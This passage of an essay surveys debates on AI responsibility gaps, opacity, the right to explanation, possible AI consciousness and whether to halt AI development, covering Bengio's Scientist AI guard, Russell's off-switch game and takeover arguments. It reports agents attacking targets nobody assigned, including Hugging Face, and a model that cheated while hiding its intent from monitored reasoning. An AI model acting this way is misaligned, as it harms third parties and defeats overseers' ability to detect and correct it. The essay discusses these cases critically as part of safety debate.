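Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects both the pessimists, some of whom want a moratorium on AI systems, and the optimists who try to bridge the gap. He sees moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. People can blame someone, demand reasons or ask for a change of behaviour, and one of these may be appropriate when another is not.

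In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener goes further and argues that too many people are responsible. He starts from the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. Kiener thinks the driver still owes the parents an answer, in which he acknowledges his part in the death, explains what happened and assures them that he took proper care. The driver would wrong them a second time if he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him.

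Kiener's general rule is that a person must answer for a harm if she caused it and had a duty to guard against harms of that type, even if she did nothing wrong. When a self-driving lorry kills someone, the engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and user may all meet this condition.

Kiener admits that his argument is not conclusive. Another philosopher, David Shoemaker, denies that the lorry driver is answerable, because the accident does not reflect any judgement the driver made. Having many responsible people may not help the victim much either, since each can shift the responsibility to another. A practical remedy is to decide in advance who must answer. For example, a law could make the company that releases a system pay for the harm it does, whoever was at fault. The victim would then know whom to approach, though the law would not settle who deserves blame.

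The responsibility gap is therefore a good reason not to use an opaque system where nobody has agreed to answer for it. It does not rule out building one, because a developer can accept responsibility beforehand. The exception is a harm so large that nobody could adequately answer or pay for it, but the objection then rests on the risk of that harm.

### Weizenbaum's programs without authors

Matthias worries about holding people responsible unfairly. Three decades earlier, Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, worried about people giving up their responsibility without noticing. His *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972) describes the programs that selected targets in Vietnam and ran war games at the Pentagon. Teams had built them over many years, and most of the original programmers had left by the time anyone used them. After that,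 no single person or small team could understand how they worked.

Weizenbaum contrasted the Pentagon's military programs with Mathlab, a program that did applied mathematics. Unless Mathlab contained a programming error, anyone who rejected its answer had to disagree with a particular mathematical theory. The military programs rested on no such theory, so a critic had none to dispute. Weizenbaum's father used to end arguments by saying "it is written", but Weizenbaum could at least read the text, imagine its author and decide whether he agreed. He wrote that programs like the Pentagon's in a very real sense have no authors.

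Weizenbaum thought that, as a result, officials were making decisions by rules that nobody could state. Nobody could change the rules either, since altering a program that no one understands will probably break it. The officials believed they were still making policy, but responsibility had "altogether evaporated". In the same article, he still wrote that computer scientists, like everyone else, are responsible for what they do and for its consequences.

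His student Ronni Rosenberg observed in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980) that people who use such programs must either redo the computer's work themselves or accept its output uncritically. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to make opaque AI acceptable by having a person approve each decision. If that person has no independent way to check the answer, she can be blamed for the decision but has added no judgement to it.

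Weizenbaum returned to the subject in "Incomprehensible Programs", a chapter of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). According to *What computers shouldn’t do*, University of St Andrews lecture notes on the book, he thought computers should not handle certain decisions, including those in law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning, especially because large AI programs are incomprehensible.

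His examples were all programs written by hand, so opacity is older than neural networks. He thought an operating system that nobody could safely change was merely inconvenient, but he objected to certain uses of such programs, in war, diplomacy and politics. But he also warned that people come to depend on these systems and then cannot abandon them, so the time to refuse one is before it becomes indispensable. That is a reason for caution about releasing a general-purpose model, which people may adopt for thousands of purposes at once.

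*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) argues that people should sometimes welcome the loss of responsibility, because people often face tragic choices in which every option may involve a serious wrong. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients might be grateful if a machine made the choice. But the family of the patient who died could still ask who had put the machine in charge and what rule it followed.

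### A refused mortgage

Another objection is that people have a right to know why a decision went against them. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends this right in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She bases it on people's interest in informed self-advocacy, which means being able to represent and pursue their own interests within an institution that has power over their lives. People need to know the rules beforehand to plan, and afterwards to challenge mistakes. Vredenburgh argues that they are entitled to a causal explanation of how the rules led to the outcome and a normative explanation of why those rules are justified.

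Suppose a bank's neural network refuses a woman a mortgage. She might want to know three things:

- **Whether the bank has its facts right.** Her file may contain a missed payment that belongs to someone with the same name. The bank can show her the file without understanding the network.
- **What would have changed the result.** The bank can alter one entry at a time and run the network again. If it approves her without the missed payment, or with £3,000 more in income, she knows what to dispute or what to aim for.
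- **Why the bank counts those facts at all.** This is the hard one. If her postcode made the difference, the bank has to defend using postcodes, and "it predicts who will default" is a poor defence if the postcode mostly stands in for race. A network may also reconstruct the same information from a dozen innocent-looking entries, and then the bank may not know which criterion it needs to defend.

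An opaque system can therefore satisfy much of the right, but it may fail on justification. It also matters how easily the woman could go elsewhere. Vredenburgh is concerned with institutions that people cannot freely avoid, so one bank among twenty is a doubtful example, though it would be a good one if all twenty used the same scoring system.

Even when a system is accurate on average, the people it gets wrong need some way to show the error. If a bank decides 10,000 applications and gets 98% of them right, 200 people receive the wrong decision, and both they and the bank need to be able to identify those mistakes. According to the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that opacity is no problem if systems serve their purposes effectively, but overall effectiveness doesn't help these 200 people. The same post quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who complains that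 when deep learning fails, its users can't tell whether the fault lies in the program, the method or a changed world.

London's warning against rejecting accurate systems because they are opaque also applies to banks. Whether an explanation is worth some loss of accuracy depends on what a person could do with it. A mortgage applicant who knows why she was refused can correct her file or save a larger deposit. Disputing a scan or meeting a requirement won't remove a patient's tumour, and most patients would probably prefer the more accurate diagnosis. The right to explanation is strongest where institutions judge people by rules they could contest or try to meet.

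In those cases, a bank that cannot justify its network's decisions should use a model it can interpret, or give the decision to a person who must state her reasons. This restricts how the bank may use the network. A researcher who trains the same network on old records, without using it to decide mortgage applications, has not violated anyone's right to an explanation.

### Systems that might have experiences

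The remaining objection could apply before anyone uses the system. Philosophers call a being that can suffer, such as a dog, a moral patient, meaning that it matters for its own sake. If an AI system were a moral patient, its makers could harm it during training and run a million copies of it without knowing they were doing anything wrong.

In *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, Butlin and Lappas (2025) argue that the possibility of conscious AI should be taken seriously. In 2023 a large team that included Butlin drew up 14 indicators of consciousness from neuroscientific theories. The team found no AI system with more than a few of them, but concluded that engineers could probably build most of them with existing techniques. The same year, the philosopher David Chalmers suggested a chance of 25% or more that successors to today's language models would be conscious within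 a decade, though he warned against taking the exact numbers too seriously.

The team assumed that running the right computations is enough for consciousness, which sceptics reject. The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks that only living things can be conscious, because the brain's predictions about the body and the world are closely tied to keeping its cells alive. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith points to large-scale patterns of electrical activity in the brain that depend on its chemistry and that ordinary computer chips do not reproduce. If either is right, a language model running on today's hardware feels nothing, however intelligent it becomes.

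Asking a model whether it has feelings won't settle the question. A system trained on human writing can describe pain whether or not it feels any, and a company can train it to deny having feelings. Butlin and Lappas think a confident denial is as misleading as a confident claim, given how much experts disagree.

Understanding a model's internal workings would help determine whether it is conscious, but would not be enough. One prominent theory holds that consciousness depends on a global workspace, and the researchers who designed a network called the Perceiver unintentionally gave it some elements of one. Even a perfect description of the workspace-like activity that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude would not settle whether Claude is conscious, because scientists disagree about which mechanisms produce consciousness. In this case, an objector who wants developers to understand their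 systems first is also asking for a theory of consciousness, which could take far longer to develop than a theory of neural networks.

In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. Butlin and Lappas disagree, arguing that if researchers found out what consciousness requires, engineers could design useful systems without it. They add that a company might create a conscious system by accident while pursuing greater capabilities, so a ban on studying consciousness would not prevent the harm.

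That reply is good against a ban on consciousness research alone, but weaker against Metzinger's full proposal, which also covers work that knowingly risks creating conscious systems. If training increasingly capable models might produce conscious ones by accident, that risk is a reason to slow the training as well as to study consciousness.

Butlin and Lappas propose five principles that organisations should adopt voluntarily, including AI companies with no interest in consciousness:

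1. Give priority to research that helps prevent the mistreatment of conscious AI systems and clarifies the risks and benefits of building them.
2. Develop conscious systems only if this contributes significantly to that research, and with effective safeguards against suffering.
3. Proceed in gradual steps, with strict safety rules and advice from outside experts.
4. Share knowledge, but withhold details that would let irresponsible people build systems they might mistreat.
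5. Avoid overconfident or misleading public statements.

They also say that an organisation that believes it has accidentally built a conscious system should generally pause its work and not deploy the system. The third principle, that organisations should understand the systems they have before starting new ones, resembles Wiener's demand that understanding keep pace with performance. All five principles depend on companies' willingness to look for unwelcome evidence, and a company that earns billions from a model has little reason to find out that the model might be suffering.

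Butlin and Lappas warn that excessive caution could also do harm, because people might neglect human welfare for the sake of machines that feel nothing, or delay useful technology to protect them. At present the evidence supports regular assessment and gradual steps more than a complete halt. But this objection, unlike the other two, could rule out building a system, not just using it, because the harm might begin in training. How much it rules out depends on how likely the system is to be conscious, and nobody can give a well-founded estimate of that.

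### What professional codes require

Engineers also have their own rules. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing professionals, revised its code of ethics in 2018. Clause 2.5 calls for "extraordinary care" in identifying and reducing the risks of machine learning. Under the same clause, if a system's "future risks cannot be reliably predicted", it "requires frequent reassessment of risk as the system evolves in use", or else "it should not be deployed".

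The clause closely fits today's AI models, but it requires less of developers than the objection from risk does. Under the clause, a company may release a model whose dangers it can't predict, as long as it keeps checking. Checking works for harms that build up slowly or that people can reverse, such as a bank's unfair refusals, but it would not work for a disaster that happened before the next check.

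The wording also concerns deployment. A laboratory that only trains and studies a model has not deployed it in the ordinary sense. A company whose staff use an unreleased model to write software arguably has, because the model is in use and can do damage. The clause therefore covers more than public release, but it does not forbid training a system that nobody understands. Researchers still have to follow the rest of the code, including its general duty to avoid harm, but that duty does not specify when to stop.

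Weizenbaum cited a programming error in September 1971 that destroyed 117 weather balloons at once, and warned that a similar error in a military system could launch nuclear missiles. He concluded that computer scientists should make the limits of their systems "brilliantly clear", and that the power of those systems should restrict what work the scientists accept. That standard applies to research, though each scientist has to decide which work to refuse.

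These ethical demands are weakly enforced. The Blog of the APA cites a 2020 survey of 22 sets of AI ethics guidelines by Thilo Hagendorff, in which transparency was the fourth most common concern, after privacy, fairness and accountability. Hagendorff also observed that AI ethics has no mechanism for enforcing its demands. Doctors who break their profession's rules can lose their licence to practise, whereas an engineer who ignored clause 2.5 of the ACM code could lose her ACM membership but still go on training models.

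## What AI researchers say about whether to continue

Professional codes leave researchers to judge for themselves when to stop, and their judgements differ widely. Some want to halt development until somebody can show that the systems are safe. Some want to build a different kind of system, while others want to continue and work urgently to understand the present kind. Still others think careful engineering is enough.

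Estimates of the danger explain only part of this disagreement. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects well-known figures' estimates of the chance of catastrophe, though they don't all mean the same thing by catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, gives over 95%. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, gives less than 0.01%. As their estimates would suggest, Yudkowsky wants a halt and LeCun doesn't. But Yoshua Bengio, who shared the award with LeCun, gives 20%, which is within Amodei's range of 10% to 25%. Yet Bengio is trying to design a replacement for the kind of system that Amodei's company sells. Bengio and Amodei seem to disagree more about how to reduce the danger than about how large it is.

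### A halt until the systems are shown to be safe

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, make the case for stopping in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In outline, they argue:

1. Developers grow AI systems by training and don't choose what those systems will want.
2. Training a system to hit a target doesn't produce a system that wants the target itself.
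3. A superintelligence that wanted something else would take the world's resources for its own purposes, and people could not stop it.
4. Developers would get only one attempt, because a failure would leave nobody to try again.

Their argument for step 2 relies on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, which left people with a taste for sweetness. People now make calorie-free sweeteners that satisfy this taste without providing energy. In the same way, a system trained to be helpful might end up pursuing something that merely coincided with helpfulness during training.

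The comparison with evolution shows that a training process can produce goals that would not be predicted from its target. But it is a single case, and evolution had no engineers who could examine animals partway through the process and correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares also need to show that great harm would almost certainly happen, whereas premise 3 of the objection is only that it could. An objector who doubts that harm is almost certain can still agree with them about stopping, since even a much smaller chance might be too high.

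In October 2025, a much wider group signed a more cautious demand, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it. It has since collected more than 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the signatories include five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time, along with religious leaders and politicians from the left and the right.

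The consensus condition would address the objection's worry about what nobody knows, and the public support condition would address its worry about consent. The Statement doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus or how to measure public support. Its prohibition covers only superintelligence, and it is positive about AI tools that could improve health and prosperity. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a stricter bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until the country has comprehensive federal rules, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

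A ban on superintelligence alone would be hard to enforce, because nobody can tell before a training run whether it will produce a superintelligence. Lawmakers would have to set an earlier limit, on something inspectors can measure. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest limiting how many computer chips anyone can hold without international monitoring, perhaps to as few as eight of the best AI chips of 2024. In November 2025, colleagues at their institute published a draft international agreement that would also limit training, to 10²⁴ arithmetic operations per model. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵, or 20 times that limit, to train GPT-4, a leading model it released in 2023.

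Yampolskiy would let companies build narrow AI for particular problems, such as working out the shapes of proteins, but never general superintelligence. He believes no amount of research could make such a system controllable, so he sees no point in the Statement's conditions. Specialised tools could provide much of the medical benefit people hope for, so his proposal gives up less than it might seem to. How much they could provide is an open question, and people who expect general systems to do the work of whole research laboratories think it is very little.

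### Whether a halt could be enforced

The usual reply to these proposals is that somebody would break the rules. Large training runs are hard to hide, since they need as much electricity as a town and thousands of specialised chips, which only a handful of companies can make. But the rules would get harder to enforce over time. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a twentyfold gap closes in a little under three years (4.3 halvings), after which a developer could train the equivalent of GPT-4 without breaking the limit.

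The draft agreement therefore also restricts research into more efficient training methods. This closes the loophole but makes the halt much more intrusive. Inspectors can count chips in a warehouse, but a better algorithm may be known to only a few people. To suppress it, a government would have to police what scientists study and publish.

Politics is at least as great an obstacle. When Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the chief executives of his main rivals supported him, but the two most important governments, those of the United States and China, didn't. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump answered, "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* described the plan as an attempt to hold China back. The two countries have since agreed to set up a hotline for reporting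 AI incidents. Amodei (2026) welcomes this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but it falls far short of a treaty.

Whether a treaty could hold depends on what each government wants most. If each would rather stop than race as long as the other stops too, good inspections might be enough, because the only reason to cheat would be fear that the other is cheating. If each would rather win no matter what the other does, the treaty would also need penalties for cheating. Trump's remark points to the second case, but a serious accident could persuade governments that winning is worth less than they thought.

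### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio thinks the danger comes mainly from building agents that pursue goals in the world. He and his colleagues proposed an alternative in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which they call Scientist AI. It would explain what it observes and answer questions, without having goals of its own. It is meant to work in three steps:

1. A world model proposes theories *T* that could explain the data *D*. It doesn't imitate what people write or assume that it is true. If a website claims that a drug is harmless, the fact to be explained is that somebody wrote this, perhaps because the drug is harmless and perhaps because they sell it.
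2. Each theory gets a weight that depends on how plausible it was to begin with, where simpler theories start ahead, and on how well it predicts the data. This is Bayes' rule: P(*T*|*D*) ∝ P(*D*|*T*) × P(*T*).
3. To answer a question *X*, a second component works out how likely each theory makes a given answer *Y*, and averages over the theories by weight: P(*Y*|*X*, *D*) = Σ P(*Y*|*X*, *T*) × P(*T*|*D*).

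Such a system could also act as a guard on an ordinary AI agent. Suppose an agent wants to run a program on a hospital's computers. One theory, with a weight of 90%, puts the chance of harm at 0.1%. A rival theory, with a weight of 10%, puts it at 30%. The average is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0309, or about 3%

Suppose a program is safe according to the favoured theory, but the worst theory that is still plausible puts the risk of harm at 30%. A guard set to block anything above 1% would stop the program. A more cautious guard would use the 30% estimate as the risk. Bengio and colleagues studied this cautious version in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Today's language models tend to settle on one confident answer, while this design is meant to account for other plausible answers.

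The design would make some progress on premise 2, because it is supposed to produce what is missing according to that premise, a probability of harm that people have reason to trust. But Bayes' rule gives good probabilities only if at least one of the theories considered is close to the truth. There are also far too many possible theories to check one by one, so a neural network would have to approximate the calculation, and that network would itself be a learned system that its makers could not fully explain. Bengio expects the approximation to improve as the system gets more computation. If he is right, making the system more powerful would also make it more trustworthy, but someone has to show this in a system of realistic size.

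An AI that only answers questions would be easy to misuse. A person could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action is most likely to achieve some goal and carrying out the answer. Bengio and his colleagues recognise that rules about how people use the system would still be necessary.

### Russell's guarantees and systems with a defined purpose

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, thinks the mistake is giving machines fixed goals. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposes machines that aim to satisfy people's preferences, are uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do.

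Russell and his colleagues showed why uncertainty might help in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose a machine is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. It has three options:

- If it simply acts, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it lets the owner decide, and she allows the action only when it is good for her, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

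The machine therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone. That reason disappears if the machine becomes certain that it knows best, and weakens if the owner often makes mistakes. It also depends on the machine having the goal Russell describes, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that in a trained system.

Russell asks developers for a quantitative case that the chance of disaster is below an agreed limit, closer to what regulators require from the makers of aircraft and nuclear power stations. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which he wrote with Bengio and many others, describes what such a case would need: a mathematical model of the world, a precise statement of which outcomes are unacceptable, and a proof that the system will avoid them with high enough probability. Such a proof could bound the risk as premise 4 requires. However, it would apply only to the modelled world,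 and even an excellent model can contain a wrong assumption, as the Castle Bravo physicists' model did about lithium. The model might be good enough for a system that only controls a robot arm, but for a system that talks to millions of people, it would have to describe how people behave.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, think the problem starts with the goal of generality itself. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they argue that engineers first decide what a system is for and under what conditions people will use it, then test whether it works under those conditions. AGI has no defined set of conditions to test because its developers want it to do everything for everyone. Gebru and Torres conclude that developers should build systems with a limited, stated purpose.

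This is close to London's rule for medical AI and leads to much the same recommendation as Yampolskiy's, but the motives differ greatly. Gebru and Torres reject talk of human extinction as part of the same ideology that produced the race for AGI, and they worry about people whom AI harms now, such as underpaid data labelers. Someone can therefore object to building general systems without believing any forecast about superintelligence.

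A possible answer to Gebru and Torres is that the user can supply the missing purpose. A hospital could test a general model thoroughly on one task, such as summarising patients' records, and use it for nothing else. That works for the hospital, but not for a chatbot that anyone can use for anything, which is how most people encounter these models.

All three alternatives face a commercial problem. Companies earn money from agents that carry out work, and a system that only answers questions, or that waits for a mathematical proof, may sell less and improve more slowly. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, began in 2025 with about $30 million in donations, a tiny sum compared with the budgets of the companies it hopes to influence. If the safer kind of system lags behind, people will keep using the other kind, and the danger will fall only a little. Bengio's guard is the most promising here because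 companies could add it to the agents they already have. Otherwise, governments would have to require every developer to meet the same standard, so that careful developers didn't lose customers. For general systems, that requirement would amount to a halt until a developer met it.

### Amodei's case for continuing

Amodei also thinks ignorance of how AI works is dangerous, and in *The Urgency of Interpretability* he calls it "basically unacceptable" for people to be totally ignorant of how very powerful systems work. He nevertheless thinks that development should go on. He argues that the forces driving the technology forward are too powerful to stop, but that people can change the order in which things happen. In his view, the most useful change would be for interpretability to mature before models become overwhelmingly powerful.

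In April 2025 he suggested three ways to arrange this. More researchers should work on interpretability. Governments should require companies to disclose their safety practices, though he thought it was too early to make them scan their models, because nobody knew what such a law should require. The United States should also restrict sales of advanced chips to China. He believed these restrictions could give democratic countries a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to understand their models before taking the last steps. If the United States and China reached that point at the same time, he thought, any slowdown would be essentially impossible.

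The argument works only if the country or company in front slows down and gives up some of its lead. It has strong reasons not to, because investors and customers reward it for pressing ahead and it can rarely be sure how far behind its rivals are. Amodei admits a further tension in his November 2026 essay, where he writes that leading the industry lets Anthropic pull other companies towards better safety practices but also speeds up the whole field.

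He has some evidence that one company's safety practices can influence its competitors. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, and he asks those who joined because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies usually become more interested in the practice, but this is his own recollection and he offers no figures. It is plausible that competition for staff spreads good habits, but much less clear that they spread faster than AI capabilities.

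### From steering to slowing down

By September 2026, Amodei had decided that steering AI development was not enough. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked targets they had not been told to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face in July. He worried that within six to twelve months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

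An Anthropic co-founder proposed that outside evaluators should work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, that companies in democratic countries should agree on limits to the speed of development, and that governments should then try to reach an agreement with China and others. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would use the extra time for better operations, alignment, interpretability and testing, and that he still wants to keep advanced chips from China. He doesn't use "pacing" to mean stopping training.

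Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense when people first proposed one in 2023, because the models of that time could not deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes current models are far more informative, and that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. This is the strongest reason for pausing later rather than earlier, and Bostrom's advice to pause once general intelligence exists follows the same logic.

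The bacteria comparison proves less than he wants. Nanda's addition network was far simpler than any chatbot of 2023, and researchers learned a good deal from it. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing also began on small models. Extra time in 2023 would have helped this kind of research, even if researchers had learned little about deception. Someone could also make the same argument about every generation of models, because the next one will always be more informative about dangerous systems.

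In the November sequel, Amodei argues that the risk from AI depends on how carefully people build the systems, and he rejects comparing it to a throw of dice with fixed odds. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", since authoritarian states might get ahead, the benefits are great, and he believes that AI can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He now wants laws that go well beyond the disclosure he asked for in 2025. According to Common Dreams, these would include mandatory risk assessments before training, independent tests with government power to block unsafe models, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to build its successor.

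In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi agrees with much of Amodei's plan but finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks AI can be built safely, or of how he would find out if he were wrong. The promise to stop depends on the company's ability to recognise when it should. thezvi would also like Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every country. His answer would show whether he disagrees with supporters of a halt about enforcement or about the benefits and dangers of AI.

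According to Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think that approving models one at a time must fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. Companies might then carry on as before with official approval. This objection follows directly from premise 2, and it is a serious difficulty for any scheme based on tests, though less so for the waiting period, which would apply whatever the tests showed. But Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, thinks the proposed waits are so short that progress could still accelerate dramatically.

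Anthropic has begun to act on its own proposals. Amodei announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. That is a real sacrifice in a competitive industry, but six weeks is far short of the one or two years Amodei speaks of needing. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, which studies AI and the law, advises judging the company by what it lobbies for. He points out that the only federal bill Anthropic had supported would have limited the government's power to block dangerous models.

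### Whether safety work can make things worse

The plan to race for understanding assumes that understanding makes people safer, but learning how a network does something may also show researchers how to make it do that better. This has already happened on a small scale. Interpretability researchers at Anthropic discovered that language models contain "induction heads", components that continue a pattern by finding where it occurred earlier in the text. Fu and colleagues used a task based on this discovery to help design a new kind of language model, described in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022).

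Interpretability would also increase AI sales, which would pay for more training. Amodei notes that banks and other institutions avoid AI for some purposes because they can't see how it reaches its decisions. Better explanations would remove that barrier, and Anthropic planned to use interpretability to gain an advantage over its competitors.

An interpretability discovery helps if it speeds up safety work more than it speeds up capabilities. It would help, for example, if it brought forward reliable tools for detecting deception by two years and more capable models by two months, but would do harm if those figures were reversed. Nobody has measured either effect. It seems likely that interpretability has so far contributed little to capabilities compared with bigger computers and better training data, which would mean it does more good than harm. Researchers could improve that balance further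 by being careful about what they publish.

Three philosophers have a more disturbing argument. Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne ask in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024) what follows if safety measures only postpone failure:

1. Sooner or later, an advanced AI system will fail in a harmful way.
2. The more powerful the system is when it fails, the more harm it will do.
3. Safety measures let developers make systems more powerful before they fail.
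4. Safety measures therefore increase the harm.

They compare improving AI safety to giving better equipment to a climber who is bound to fall. The equipment lets him climb higher, so he falls further. Suppose that an AI system without safety measures would fail early and kill 1,000 people, while one with good safety measures would fail later and kill a million. If the failure is certain, the safety measures lead to 999,000 more deaths. If they have some chance *q* of preventing the failure, the expected number of deaths is (1 − *q*) × 1,000,000, which is below 1,000 only when *q* is above 99.9%.

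The weak points are the assumptions that failure is inevitable and that safety measures do nothing to limit its size. Some measures clearly do limit it, since a barrier around a test or a restriction on what an agent may access can keep a powerful system's mistake small. People also learn from failures they survive, though the evidence on this is mixed. The July attack on Hugging Face did little lasting damage and helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown, which suggests small early failures are useful. But if the industry fixes the particular fault and then moves faster, the next failure may be larger.

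Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne's argument applies best to safety measures that hide a problem. For example, the OpenAI model learned to cheat without writing down its intention, so a developer who looked only at its written reasoning would have gained false confidence and kept going. A tool that detects problems without removing them gives the developer a reason to stop, but it makes people safer only if the developer does stop. The argument is therefore much more damaging to a plan that combines safety work with rapid progress than to one that puts safety work first.

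### AI as an ordinary technology

Some researchers think the debate over whether to continue rests on an exaggerated idea of what AI is. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue this in *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool, that people can and should stay in control of it, and that doing so requires neither drastic laws nor a scientific breakthrough. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

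In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate three things that forecasts often treat as one. New methods, such as a better way to train a model, can appear quickly. Useful products based on those methods take longer, and people and organisations take longer still to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the large economic effects to take decades, which would leave time to notice and correct problems. They also think superintelligence, as usually described, is an incoherent idea. As AI improves, they expect more and more human work to consist of supervising it with methods that engineers know from other fields, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may access.

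Narayanan and Kapoor argue against a halt on the grounds that, if AI is a normal technology, measures designed to contain a superintelligence would make things much worse. For instance, allowing only a few licensed companies to work on advanced models would give those companies enormous power and make everyone else depend on them. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather reduce uncertainty and build resilience, so that society can absorb harm whatever its source.

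Building resilience is good advice on almost any view, because better-defended computer systems help against both criminals and runaway agents. But Narayanan and Kapoor describe their forecast as the median outcome and say they cannot be certain of it. A person could agree that AI will most likely turn out to be a normal technology and still see a 10% chance that it won't. The objection from risk is about that 10% chance, and resilience may be little use against the worst outcomes.

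The July 2026 attack fits either view. Someone who thinks like Narayanan and Kapoor would say that OpenAI ran a dangerous test behind inadequate barriers, much as a chemical company might, and that ordinary engineering can fix this. To Amodei, the important fact was that hundreds of agents cooperated on attacks nobody had asked for. If such incidents become rarer as companies improve their barriers, that will favour the first reading, and if they continue regardless, the second.

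LeCun's doubts are about the present methods. A language model writes one piece of a word at a time, and he has argued that small errors must therefore build up. If each step has a chance *e* of making the answer unacceptable, and the errors are independent and permanent, the chance that an answer of *n* steps stays acceptable is (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is 1%, that chance is about 37% after 100 steps and 0.004% after 1,000. He also thinks text alone can't teach a system how the physical world works, which a young child or a cat learns by watching and acting.

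The formula is right, but the assumptions behind it have not held up well. Current models correct many of their mistakes, so an error need not be permanent. OpenAI reports that its agents now complete nearly half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and these tasks involve many thousands of steps. LeCun's point about the physical world has held up better, because models still do most of their work on computers.

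Even if LeCun is right that today's methods will fall short, his view postpones the ethical question more than it answers it. He wants to build machines that learn a model of the world and plan using it, under built-in objectives meant to keep them safe. He compares their development to that of jet engines, which became reliable through years of refinement. But his machines would also be learned systems, and if they reached general intelligence, people would have to ask again whether anyone understood them. Jet engines also failed many times before they became reliable, and each failure left most of the world unaffected, which might not be true of a failure in a generally intelligent system.

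### What researchers say in surveys

Prominent people hold each of the four positions, so counting them gives little idea of what ordinary researchers think. Surveys give a better idea, though the results depend on who took part and what they were asked.

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of the field that included a survey of 475 people, about two thirds of them academics. According to the chapter on AGI, 70% opposed halting research aimed at AGI until there is a way to fully control such systems, so that they operate safely and for the benefit of humanity. Opponents of a halt often cite this figure, but requiring full control sets a very high bar. Someone who thinks that full control is impossible, and that good control would be enough, would have to oppose the proposal, as would someone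 who wanted a slowdown rather than a halt.

Other answers in the same survey suggest why so many respondents were relaxed about continuing. Some 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI, and people who believe a danger is far away have little reason to stop work because of it. And 77% preferred aiming for systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly.

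AI Impacts has run a larger series of surveys since 2016, inviting everyone who published in leading AI journals or at leading AI conferences in a given year. Among other things, it asks them when there will be a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
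| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

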